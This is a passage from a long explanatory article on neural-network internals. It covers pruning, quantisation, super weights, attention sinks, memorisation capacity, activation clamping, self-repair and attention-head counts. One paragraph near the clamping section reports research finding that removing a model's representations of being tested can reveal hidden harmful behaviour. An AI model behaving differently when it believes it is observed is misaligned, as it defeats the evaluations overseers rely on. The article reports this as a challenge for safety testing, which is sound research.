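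For a model with seven billion weights, that table of second derivatives would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use shortcuts. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the activations it receives, because even a large weight has very little effect if its input is nearly always zero.

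### Pruning language models

*SparseGPT* (2023) reports that at least half the weights in very large language models can be set to zero in one pass, without retraining and with little loss of accuracy. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, cite a range of 30 to 50 per cent for pruning without retraining, with a sharp threshold beyond which performance collapses.

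Removing whole layers does harm much sooner. *PIP* (2025) reports perplexity for OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 13 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 13 equally likely next tokens.

| Share of the model removed | Perplexity of OPT-1.3B | Perplexity of OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16.9 | 13.2 |
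| 12.5% | 20.4 | 15.6 |
| about 21% | 38.7 | 19.8 |
| about 30% | 98.9 | 35.3 |

The larger model is affected less. Newer models have usually trained on far more text for their size than OPT, so a smaller share of their weights may be redundant.

Perplexity can also miss some of the damage. According to *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), pruned models tend to get stuck repeating the same words or phrases. Fine-tuning restores some of the lost knowledge but doesn't fully stop the repetition. Replacing a few likely tokens where a loop begins often prevents it.

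### Rounding to sixteen values

Engineers also save memory by quantisation, storing each weight with fewer bits. Language models commonly use 16 bits per weight. A weight stored in four bits can take only 16 different values.

If a block of weights runs from −0.6 to 0.6, sixteen evenly spaced values across that range are 0.08 apart. The simplest method moves each weight to the nearest of these values, so 0.3 becomes 0.28 and 0.1 becomes 0.12. Under the second-order formula, moving a weight from 0.3 to 0.28 increases the loss only 1/225 as much as deleting it, because the change is 15 times smaller and the increase is proportional to the square of the change.

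Now suppose the block also contains a single weight of 6. The 16 values have to stretch from −0.6 to 6, so they are 0.44 apart:

| Original weight | Rounded, without the outlier | Rounded, with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| −0.1 | −0.12 | −0.16 |

The difference between 0.3 and 0.1 has disappeared. Engineers can avoid this by using smaller blocks or storing the outlier separately at full precision.

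With care, a capable model can run on four-bit weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, to work with most of its weights stored in a four-bit format. For most weights in such a model, the difference between 0.3 and 0.28 has no effect a user would notice, but the difference between 0.3 and 0.1 might still matter, especially if many weights changed at once.

### One weight that wrecks a model

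Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, depends on a single weight out of nearly seven billion. They call it a super weight. They measured accuracy across seven tests, and perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
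| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Some of those 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9 per cent.

Super weights are easy to find because they produce huge activations. In the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, a matrix called the down projection combines the activations of many hidden units into the layer's output. Yu and colleagues ran one prompt through the model and looked for a down projection with a huge value in both its input and its output. The position of the input value gives the super weight's column, and the position of the output value gives its row. They then removed that weight and searched again. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super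 weights, and the highest count was six.

Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the effect in five models. Setting two weights to zero in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951, close to what it would get by guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens. In Mistral-7B, setting one weight to zero made the perplexity too large to compute. In five other models, setting the largest weights in the down projections to zero had no effect. They take this as a sign that not every language model has super weights. But they chose those weights by size alone and didn't search for spikes in the activations, so they may have missed super weights in these models.

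A weight can be essential to a network and still be a poor choice for fine-tuning. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and the model's accuracy on a science quiz fell from 61 per cent to about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. Accuracy fell because the rest of the network had adapted to the original values of those weights. Fine-tuning 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64 per cent, though they ran this comparison with only one seed.

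The exact value of a super weight still isn't critical. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3, and found that making them somewhat larger improved accuracy very slightly. An explanation of why the model works therefore needs to include the fact that the weight is large, but not its value to the third decimal place.

### The job of a super weight

Three groups of researchers have independently described parts of the same mechanism in Llama-2-7B. Yu and colleagues list one super weight for this model, at row 2533, column 7890 of an early down projection. It passes the activation of hidden unit 7890 to position 2533 in the list of activations the model carries forward for each token.

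Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already noticed position 2533 in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A typical activation in this model is about 0.2 in size, but position 2533 holds a value of around 2,500 on the first token of any text. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations they examined in a short text were this extreme, and these occurred only on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

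Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, found unit 7890 while studying why the first token is special. A token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. At most positions, the attention heads average over several tokens, which evens out extreme values. The first token has nothing to average with, so it stays unusual, and unit 7890 responds strongly to it. The super weight then amplifies the response and sends it to position 2533. To test the first step of this account, they prevented the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier tokens, and the model began to treat it like a first token.

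Later layers add only small amounts to the huge value, so it remains until the last few layers cancel it. Before each attention step, the model rescales every token's activations to a standard overall size. On the first token, this leaves a couple of large numbers and makes the rest almost zero. The attention heads therefore receive nearly the same input from the first token whatever word it is, and many heads direct most of their attention to it. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

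This is useful because a head's shares of attention must add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant, the head must attend to something, and the first token is a harmless default. The information from that token hardly varies, so it works like a bias in a model built without ordinary bias parameters.

Sun, Chen and colleagues have good evidence that the four massive activations serve only as constants. The model collapsed when they set these activations to zero, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 when they set them to their average values instead. They also trained a small GPT-2 model in which each attention head had its own learned constant to attend to. It performed as well as an ordinary one and developed no massive activations.

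The super weight does more than produce the constant. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight in Llama-7B but restored the massive activation, average accuracy recovered only to 50 per cent. The weight also affects all the other tokens, and nobody has explained those effects as fully.

### What sets its size and place

The need for a constant doesn't explain why the activation should be 2,500 and not 250. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a series of seven-billion-parameter models to find out which design choices matter:

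| Version of the model | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 9.8 | 520 |
| Rescaling replaced by a tanh-like function | 10.0 | 153 |

The last two versions predict text at least as well as the standard one and still have attention sinks. So a model can get its default target without the enormous values, which are a side effect of where designers usually place the rescaling. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, likewise trace the values in Qwen3-4B to the rescaling and feed-forward weights of a single layer. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that adding gates that let attention heads reduce their own output also suppresses massive activations.

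In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that the peak size the values reach during training is roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the weight decay roughly halves the peak. Which positions hold the largest values depends on the random seed. In three training runs of the same 410-million-parameter model, the three largest values were at positions 357, 130 and 966; 110, 345 and 27; and 424, 584 and 216. In each run, these positions emerged early and then stayed the same.

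A super weight may therefore be the best-explained individual number in any large language model. Its function explains why some weight has to be large, the architecture and weight decay help to explain how large, and the random seed probably determined its position. Few other weights are likely to be explained this well, because changing just one of them usually has no visible effect. In some models, the important unit is larger than a single weight. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* studies models that choose among many feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token, and finds that a very small number of experts are pivotal.

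### Bits per parameter

If most weights matter only in large groups, one can measure how much information a whole group stores. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a birthplace chosen at random from 256 cities takes 8 bits to specify. If a trained model gives the correct city a probability of one half, it has stored 7 of those bits and is missing 1.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts, such as the biographies of people who don't exist. Because they had generated the facts at random, they knew exactly how many bits the facts contained. The models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about half that when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to eight bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to four bits reduced it to 0.7 bits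 per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random tokens instead of facts. A sequence of 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern that could help a model predict it. They trained models on more and more of this data until the total amount memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

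The two figures measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the second as a refinement of the first. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could use in other contexts, and their models also had to learn the sentences around the facts. Morris and colleagues counted anything that made the exact training sequences easier to predict. The result also depends on the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and different small transformers, and gets only 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 for a small trained addition to an existing model, and calls this a lower bound because the training was short.

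For a model with seven billion parameters, the figures come to:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.78 | 0.7 gigabytes |
| Invented facts | 2 | 1.75 gigabytes |
| Random tokens | 3.6 | 3.15 gigabytes |
| Size of the file at 16 bits per weight | 16 | 14 gigabytes |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 2 bits per parameter would be enough for such a model to hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The table also helps to explain why rounding works, since most of the 16 bits in a weight hold no information about the data. But if a model had memorised 3.6 bits per parameter, no rounding method could keep all of it in a file that stores only 3 bits per parameter.

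### Facts and general rules

These measurements support Lillicrap and Kording's view, since they show that a model can store billions of separate facts. But the experiments used data that contained only separate facts or noise, so they measure the most that a model of that kind could memorise under those conditions. They don't measure how much a model trained on ordinary text has memorised.

Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could memorise about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 or so tokens. It can therefore have stored only a tiny part of its training text, and must predict the rest using regularities. In experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised until they reached capacity. As the datasets grew further, the models memorised less about individual examples and began to generalise.

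Regularities take up space as well, and nobody has measured how much. A person learns an estimated 1.5 megabytes about their own language. At 2 bits per parameter, a network that stored language as efficiently as people do would need about six million parameters for it, less than a thousandth of a seven-billion-parameter model. Networks may well need far more, and much of what they learn, such as how to continue an argument or a computer program, is hard to classify as either fact or rule.

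The figures are also averages over a whole network. In the tyre and snow example, changing one fact changed all four weights, so even if a model stores exactly 2 bits per parameter, the weight of 0.3 does not necessarily store two specific bits.

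## Whether the effect of clamping activations can be foretold

Clamping overwrites an activation while the network runs and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas deleting a weight changes the network on every input. Anyone with an open model can see the effect of a clamp by running the remaining layers, but predicting it is much harder. For the XOR network, the three equations are enough. Nobody can follow a language model's billions of multiplications by hand, so a prediction has to come from something shorter than the run itself, such as a slope measured on the unclamped network, the results of a few earlier clamps, or an idea of what the activation represents.

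### Ways to overwrite an activation

Zero ablation sets an activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. Patching replaces it with the value it had on another input. Researchers call this resample ablation when they pick the other input at random, just to destroy the information.

Clamping a feature changes many activations at once, because a feature usually corresponds to a pattern across a whole layer, called a direction. If h is the layer's list of activations, v the direction (scaled to length 1) and c the chosen strength, the new activations are

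h′ = h + (c − v·h) v

For example, if h is (3, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the feature's strength v·h is 2.6. Clamping it to 0 changes the activations to (1.44, −1.08), so both units change and neither becomes zero.

These methods can give different answers about the same part. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on a common scale. They pair a true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts. If a unit's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, then clamping it to v gives a dose of

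λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the unit its partner's value. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 on the true statement, 1 on the false one and 1.5 on average:

| Intervention on the true statement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 |
| midpoint of the pair | 2 | 0 |
| mean ablation | 1.5 | −0.5 |
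| patching from the false statement | 1 | −1 |
| zero ablation | 0 | −2 |

Zero ablation pushes the unit twice as far past the midpoint as the false statement does, so it is not neutral here. It would be neutral for a unit whose two values were 1 and −1, because zero would be the midpoint.

The choice can matter a great deal when researchers ablate many units. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, overwrote a random half of the units in Mistral 7B's attention heads and measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right:

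| Replacement value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (original model) | 60.1% |
| the unit's most common value | 51.3% |
| the unit's average | 49.7% |
| zero | 48.0% |
| its value on random characters | 27.0% |
| its value on text written by another model | 17.9% |

In an image classifier, replacing activations with their most common value, their average or zero worked about equally well. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that an ablation does damage both by removing the information the unit carried and by giving later layers values they don't normally receive. Only the first kind of damage shows what the unit was for. Zeroing the massive activations in Llama-2-7B, which the model needs only as constants, is an extreme case of the second kind.

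### Forecasting from a slope

The standard quick forecast multiplies the change in the activation by a gradient:

Δy ≈ g Δa

Here y is an output, a is the activation, and g is how fast y rises as a rises. One backward pass gives g for every activation, so a researcher can forecast the effects of thousands of clamps without running any of them.

Suppose the activation a is normally 3 and feeds a single ReLU unit, so that y = 4 × max(0, a − 1). Then y is 8 and the gradient is 4.

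| Clamp a to | Forecast for y | Actual y |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| −2 | −12 | 0 |

The forecast is exact until a falls below 1, where the ReLU switches off. It can also miss an effect entirely. If a starts at 0.5, the unit is off and the gradient is zero, so the forecast is no change in y, but clamping a to 3 raises y to 8. In a deep network, one large clamp can switch many units on or off, which changes the totals in later layers.

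Like the formula for deleting weights, the slope also treats the effects of clamps as additive. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that the effects of clamping attention heads often don't add up, because two heads may do the same job. They also review evidence that looking at a head is a poor substitute for testing it. In one early study, heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads that attended less strongly, but to rare words, were essential.

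### Rescaling

A simple forecast of the effect of removing a head can be wrong even in the last layer, where no later layers can change their output in response. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Before computing the scores, it divides the final activations by a number S that reflects their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, which increases the effect of everything that remains on the logits.

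Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the result. Call the head's own contribution to the correct token's score its direct effect, d, and assume that ablation reduces it to zero. With r = S/S′, the score changes by

Δscore = (r − 1) × score − r × d

When a head contributes 0.5 to a score of 10, removing it would lower the score by 0.5 if the scale didn't change. With r = 1.02, the score falls by only 0.31. With r = 1.06, it rises by 0.07, so removing a helpful head makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer.

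They measured r for one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most. On those tokens, r was above 1 in 91 per cent of cases with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Across several models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as rough because they had to cap some extreme values. This failure is easy to fix for a last-layer head because S′ takes only a short calculation. It is harder to fix for earlier heads because other layers respond too.

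### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a layer lowered the score of the model's preferred token by less than the layer's direct effect on that score. One would expect the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers also lose whatever they were getting from the ablated layer. The researchers used a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They calculated each layer's direct effect, then ablated the layer by patching in its output from other prompts.

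For most layers and prompts, the preferred token's score fell by less than the direct effect. When the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so a forecast based on the direct effect would have been more than three times the actual drop.

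The name comes from the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. It isn't obvious why training would produce this response, since nobody removes a model's layers in normal use. The response appeared even though McGrath and colleagues trained this model without dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off and that some researchers had suspected was the cause.

On average, the compensation was fairly regular. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation between prompts in the size of the compensation. But these prompts were all of one type, and the researchers ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for some models, and found that compensation was much noisier. It could offset most of a head's effect on one token and almost none on another. Sometimes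 it was larger than the head's original contribution, and for some heads the direct effect did not predict the effect of ablation.

They traced part of the compensation to a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer, but the neurons varied with the prompt. Among the tokens with the most compensation for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was one of the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 per cent of those tokens. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation or follow simple rules.

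### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues disagree, and think that much of what looks like repair was already there before anyone ablated anything. Suppose an early part adds 1 to a score, and a later part always subtracts 70% of whatever the early part adds. Together they add 0.3. If we remove the early part, the later part subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The later part has only followed its usual rule, but the smaller drop looks like a repair of 0.7. Rushing and Nanda had described this pattern as one source of self-repair, and Ahmad and colleagues claim that it is the main one.

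Removing a part can't settle the matter, because it tests only one value. A backup that switches on in an emergency and a counterweight that responds in proportion could both give the same result. So Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose. They asked four open models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers clamped these core neurons at different doses and measured how much other parts of the network then contributed. They expected a straight line:

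E(λ) = b + γλ

Here E is a part's contribution to the correct verdict, b is that contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is the part's response to the core neurons. With b = 0.5 and γ = −2.5, E is −2 (against the verdict) when the core is intact, 0.5 when the core's signal is gone, and 3 when the signal is reversed.

The lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 per cent of the part's range. Of the 81 parts that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Beyond a dose of −1, where the core neurons leave their natural range, the response levelled off and the line no longer applied.

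This is the best evidence so far that the size of a response can be forecast, but the test was fairly easy because the new doses lay between ones the researchers had already tried. They also admit that another smooth curve might have fitted as well. Most of their evidence comes from the true-or-false task, where they chose parts whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. On sentences like the earlier one about Anna and Tom, seven of the ten attention heads that their clamp could affect in GPT-2 Small also followed a straight line, and all seven acted as counterweights. The noise that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text may come partly from mixing many tasks, in which case a line for one task wouldn't help much with another. Clamps could also interact. In the models with two core neurons, clamping both by a small amount had more effect than the separate effects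 of clamping each alone added together.

### Layers that undo each other

Whole layers can respond in proportion too. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a list of activations kept for each token. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's output often points partly against the output of the layer just before it. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this.

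To check that one layer was responding to the other, the researchers scaled a layer's output by factors from 0 to 2 before passing it on. The next layer's opposition to that output grew almost linearly with the factor. When they removed the output completely, the next layer sometimes pushed in the direction of the removed output instead, especially early in the network.

They also used slopes to find out which changes the next layer would cancel or amplify. If a layer adds one unit along some direction and the next layer responds with k units along it, the total is 1 + k. For the directions that mattered most in a layer's output, k was often near −1, which cancels almost all of the change, or near 0.5, which increases it by about half. Two clamps of the same size can therefore have very different effects, and the slopes can help predict the difference.

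Each layer only adds to the list, so if one is removed, the later layers still receive what the earlier ones added. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier research on image classifiers in which layers often didn't depend on one another, and Patrawala and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lad and co-authors in which language models withstood having layers swapped. But removing about 30 per cent of an OPT model did serious damage.

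### Clamping a concept

Besides forecasting scores, an experimenter who knows what a feature represents can try to forecast what the model will write. In 2024 Anthropic let the public try a version of its model Claude with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge clamped to a high value, and the model mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. Anthropic also found that year that effective steering could require clamping a feature to as much as ten times its normal maximum. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be because the next layer cancels weaker pushes, and its ability to do so begins to weaken once the previous layer's output more than doubles. They have not tested this explanation on steering itself.

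*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) tests more precise forecasts on Claude models from late 2025. The researchers start with the same kind of slope as g in Δy ≈ g Δa. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final activations, at the same token and later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts. This gives them a direction for every word in the vocabulary that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word at some point. They can then swap two words by exchanging the strengths of their directions and leaving the rest of the layer unchanged.

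One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Someone who knew what the direction stood for and how many legs an ant has could have predicted this without tracing the model's arithmetic.

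They repeated this on 50 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step. In another test, they made the same swaps, such as France for China, in prompts asking for different facts, including the capital, language and continent.

| Test | Forecast answer came top |
|---|---|
| Unspoken step, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Unspoken step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Unspoken step, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
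| One swap, many questions | 40% |
| One swap, many questions, double strength | 53% |

These results are impressive for models of this size, because a random change would almost never produce the right number of legs, but the swaps are far from reliable. They worked best for countries and badly for number words, and most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly active. Researchers can check how active the concept is before clamping anything, so they could predict some of the failures.

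### What the clamp leaves alone

A clamp can change a model's answers about something without changing how the model handles it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and used a clamp to swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question. It then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, answers about the language matched the swap almost every time, while continuations of the text were largely unaffected.

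They found the same split in a task about line lengths. After a swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, the model gave the length of a 46-character line as 65, yet it still broke its own lines in the right place. Someone who took the swap to mean that the model now represented the line as longer would have predicted the wrong line breaks. The model evidently had another copy of the information, which the clamp didn't change.

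In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. They expected this to harm reasoning more than routine processing, and it did. The strongest ablation reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken step to nearly zero, but hardly changed scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements. However, translation, summarising and sonnet writing also got much worse, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't always obvious in advance which tasks the ablation will harm.

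A milder version of the ablation made Sonnet 4.5 write in a more detached and mechanical way, both when it was asked to describe its stream of consciousness and when it was asked to imagine a person waiting by the phone for bad news. Other changes of the same overall size had little effect on tone, so the direction of a change mattered more than its size.

Side effects like these make clamping harder to use in safety tests. The researchers report that removing a model's representations of being tested can bring out harmful behaviour that had been hidden. To interpret such a result, a tester has to know whether the model behaved that way because it no longer represented the situation as a test or because the clamp had damaged something else.

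### Small changes and natural values

Large clamps can have predictable effects. Replacing "spider" with "ant" is a substantial change, yet swaps of that kind gave the predicted answer in more than half of the trials on all three models. The ReLU example and the way the counterweights' response levels off do, however, fit the pattern of small clamps being predictable and large ones not.

A small change can also have a large effect. The Anthropic researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" and replaced the country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the activations moved smoothly as the blend changed. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a certain blend. A slope measured well away from that blend would not predict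 the switch.

The effect of clamping activations seems easier to predict when the clamp leaves the network with activations that could occur in ordinary use and when the task uses the clamped part. When both conditions hold, researchers can now often predict the direction of the effect and sometimes the network's exact answer. Predicting the size of the effect usually takes a few trial clamps on the same task.

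The learned weights can help predict the effect of clamping before any trial. Ahmad and colleagues used only the stored weights to compare what the core neurons write into the network with what each later part reads from it. Parts with a closer match tended to respond more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models. The comparison predicts which parts will respond most, but not whether they will support or oppose the core.

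Nearly all of these predictions concern a single token or a short answer. When a clamped model writes a whole page, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so a slight change near the beginning can make the rest of the text very different. Researchers can sometimes predict the page's subject, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but not its specific content.

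## What decides the number of attention heads and the use of biases

People decide how many attention heads a model has and whether its layers have biases, while training sets the values of the weights. They often choose a setting because it did slightly better than similar settings in a trial, suits a chip, or was used in an earlier model. *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) begins with the observation that transformers usually have 8, 12 or 16 heads per layer because a previous model did.

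GPT-3's width, the number of activations it carries for each token, partly explains why it has 96 attention heads rather than 80. Designers have traditionally divided the width equally among the heads. GPT-3's width is 12,288, so each of its 96 heads gets 128 activations, while 80 heads would need 153.6 each, which is impossible. But 64 or 128 heads would also have divided the width evenly, so arithmetic only narrows the choice.

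### Dividing the width

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and, with it, the division of the model's width among attention heads. Its standard model had a width of 512 and eight heads, so each head worked with queries and keys of 64 numbers. Adding heads barely changes the number of parameters, because the heads share the same attention matrices, which hold about a million weights per layer.

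It does change what each head can do. A head scores a pair of tokens x and x′ by computing

score = xᵀ M x′

where M is the product of its query and key matrices. Although M has 512 × 512 entries, its rank is at most the head size, 64, which means that 64 rank-one matrices are enough to build it. Doubling the number of heads gives the layer twice as many separate patterns of attention, but halves the maximum rank of each.

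Separate patterns are useful because a head returns a weighted average. If a verb needs information about its subject and its object, one head that attends equally to both returns a blend, while two heads can keep them apart. Vaswani and colleagues gave this reason for having several heads, but they chose the number by experiment. They trained versions of the model to translate English into German and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations:

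| Heads | Head size | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 5.00 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 4.91 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 5.01 | 25.4 |

One head is clearly worse, but the results give no real reason to prefer 16 heads or 8. *SAS* (2025) reports that the number of heads had a similarly small effect in a language model with 125 million parameters and a width of 768. Perplexity fell from 6.08 with one head to 5.82 with 12, then rose gradually up to 96 heads.

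Averaging may not be the only problem with a single head. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) reports that several heads helped even on a task that required attention to just one place.

### Removing heads after training

In 2019, two groups found that trained models did not need many of their heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied a translation model with 16 heads per layer. They removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) one at a time. Only eight removals had a statistically significant effect on translation quality, and four of those improved it.

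Michel and colleagues found that most layers could work with a single head if the rest of the model stayed intact. But the translation model's score fell by more than 13 BLEU points when they left only one head in the last layer that connects the translation to the source sentence. When they removed heads from across all layers at once, they could cut about 20 per cent of the heads in the translation model and 40 per cent in BERT before performance dropped sharply.

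In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each encoder head an adjustable gate, penalised open gates, and continued training so the model could adapt. An English–Russian model kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The remaining heads mostly had recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word, to a verb's subject or to the rarest word in the sentence.

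Starting with 10 heads might not have worked as well as pruning down to 10. In preliminary experiments by Voita and colleagues, models trained from scratch with the smaller number scored slightly lower than pruned ones, by 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU. Extra heads may make it easier for a model to learn useful roles for them during training. Michel and colleagues found that all heads mattered about equally in the first two passes through the data, and that the unimportant ones became distinct only later.

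*Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* reports the opposite result for a small four-layer transformer on two sentence-classification tasks. Accuracy with 10 heads was within one percentage point of accuracy with 32, and training with 10 from the start worked slightly better than pruning 32 down to 10. The researchers had estimated the number in advance by measuring how many independent directions the token embeddings vary along. They present this method as a hypothesis that passed a test and don't claim to have derived the head count.

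In some artificial tasks, theorists can predict how many heads a layer needs. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) describes a task in which the next token depends on an earlier token, and the model has to work out how many places back that token is. A mathematical construction uses one head for each possible distance. Adding heads improved trained models only up to that number. In the solvable model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a layer with H heads that has to find F hidden features can lose about H − F heads without much harm.

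Nobody knows the equivalent of F for ordinary text. Counting the jobs might not give the number of heads anyway, since one computation can span most of the heads in a layer.

### The low-rank argument

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical reason to limit the number of heads. It proves that a head can produce any attention pattern over n tokens if its size is at least n and the tokens' embeddings are linearly independent. If the head size is smaller than n, some patterns are impossible.

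The smallest example has two tokens, with embeddings 1 and 0, and a head of size 1. The second token's query is its embedding times a weight, so the query is always 0. Both of the token's scores are therefore 0, and it attends equally to the two tokens whatever the weights are.

They compared this theory with results for BERT-large, which has a width of 1,024 and saw mostly sequences of 128 tokens in training. The head size falls below 128 once there are more than eight heads:

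| Heads | Head size | Question answering (F1) | Inference between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 90.89 | 85.0% |
| 16 | 64 | 90.61 | 84.5% |
| 32 | 32 | 90.45 | 84.4% |

Performance falls where predicted, but only slightly. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proposed making the head size equal to the sequence length and choosing the number of heads separately. Designers now choose the number of heads separately, but they can't match head size to sequence length, because models now process texts of 100,000 tokens or more with heads of a few hundred numbers at most. These models evidently work without being able to produce every possible pattern of attention.

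Some tasks need large heads. According to *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025), transformers fail to learn a regression rule from examples in their input unless the head size is nearly as large as the number of variables. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes tasks that favour many small heads. A model of width 128 could solve one of them with 128 heads of size 1, though that setting slowed learning on another task. The best way to divide a model's width into heads therefore depends on the task, and a language model has to handle many tasks.

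### Head counts in 2026

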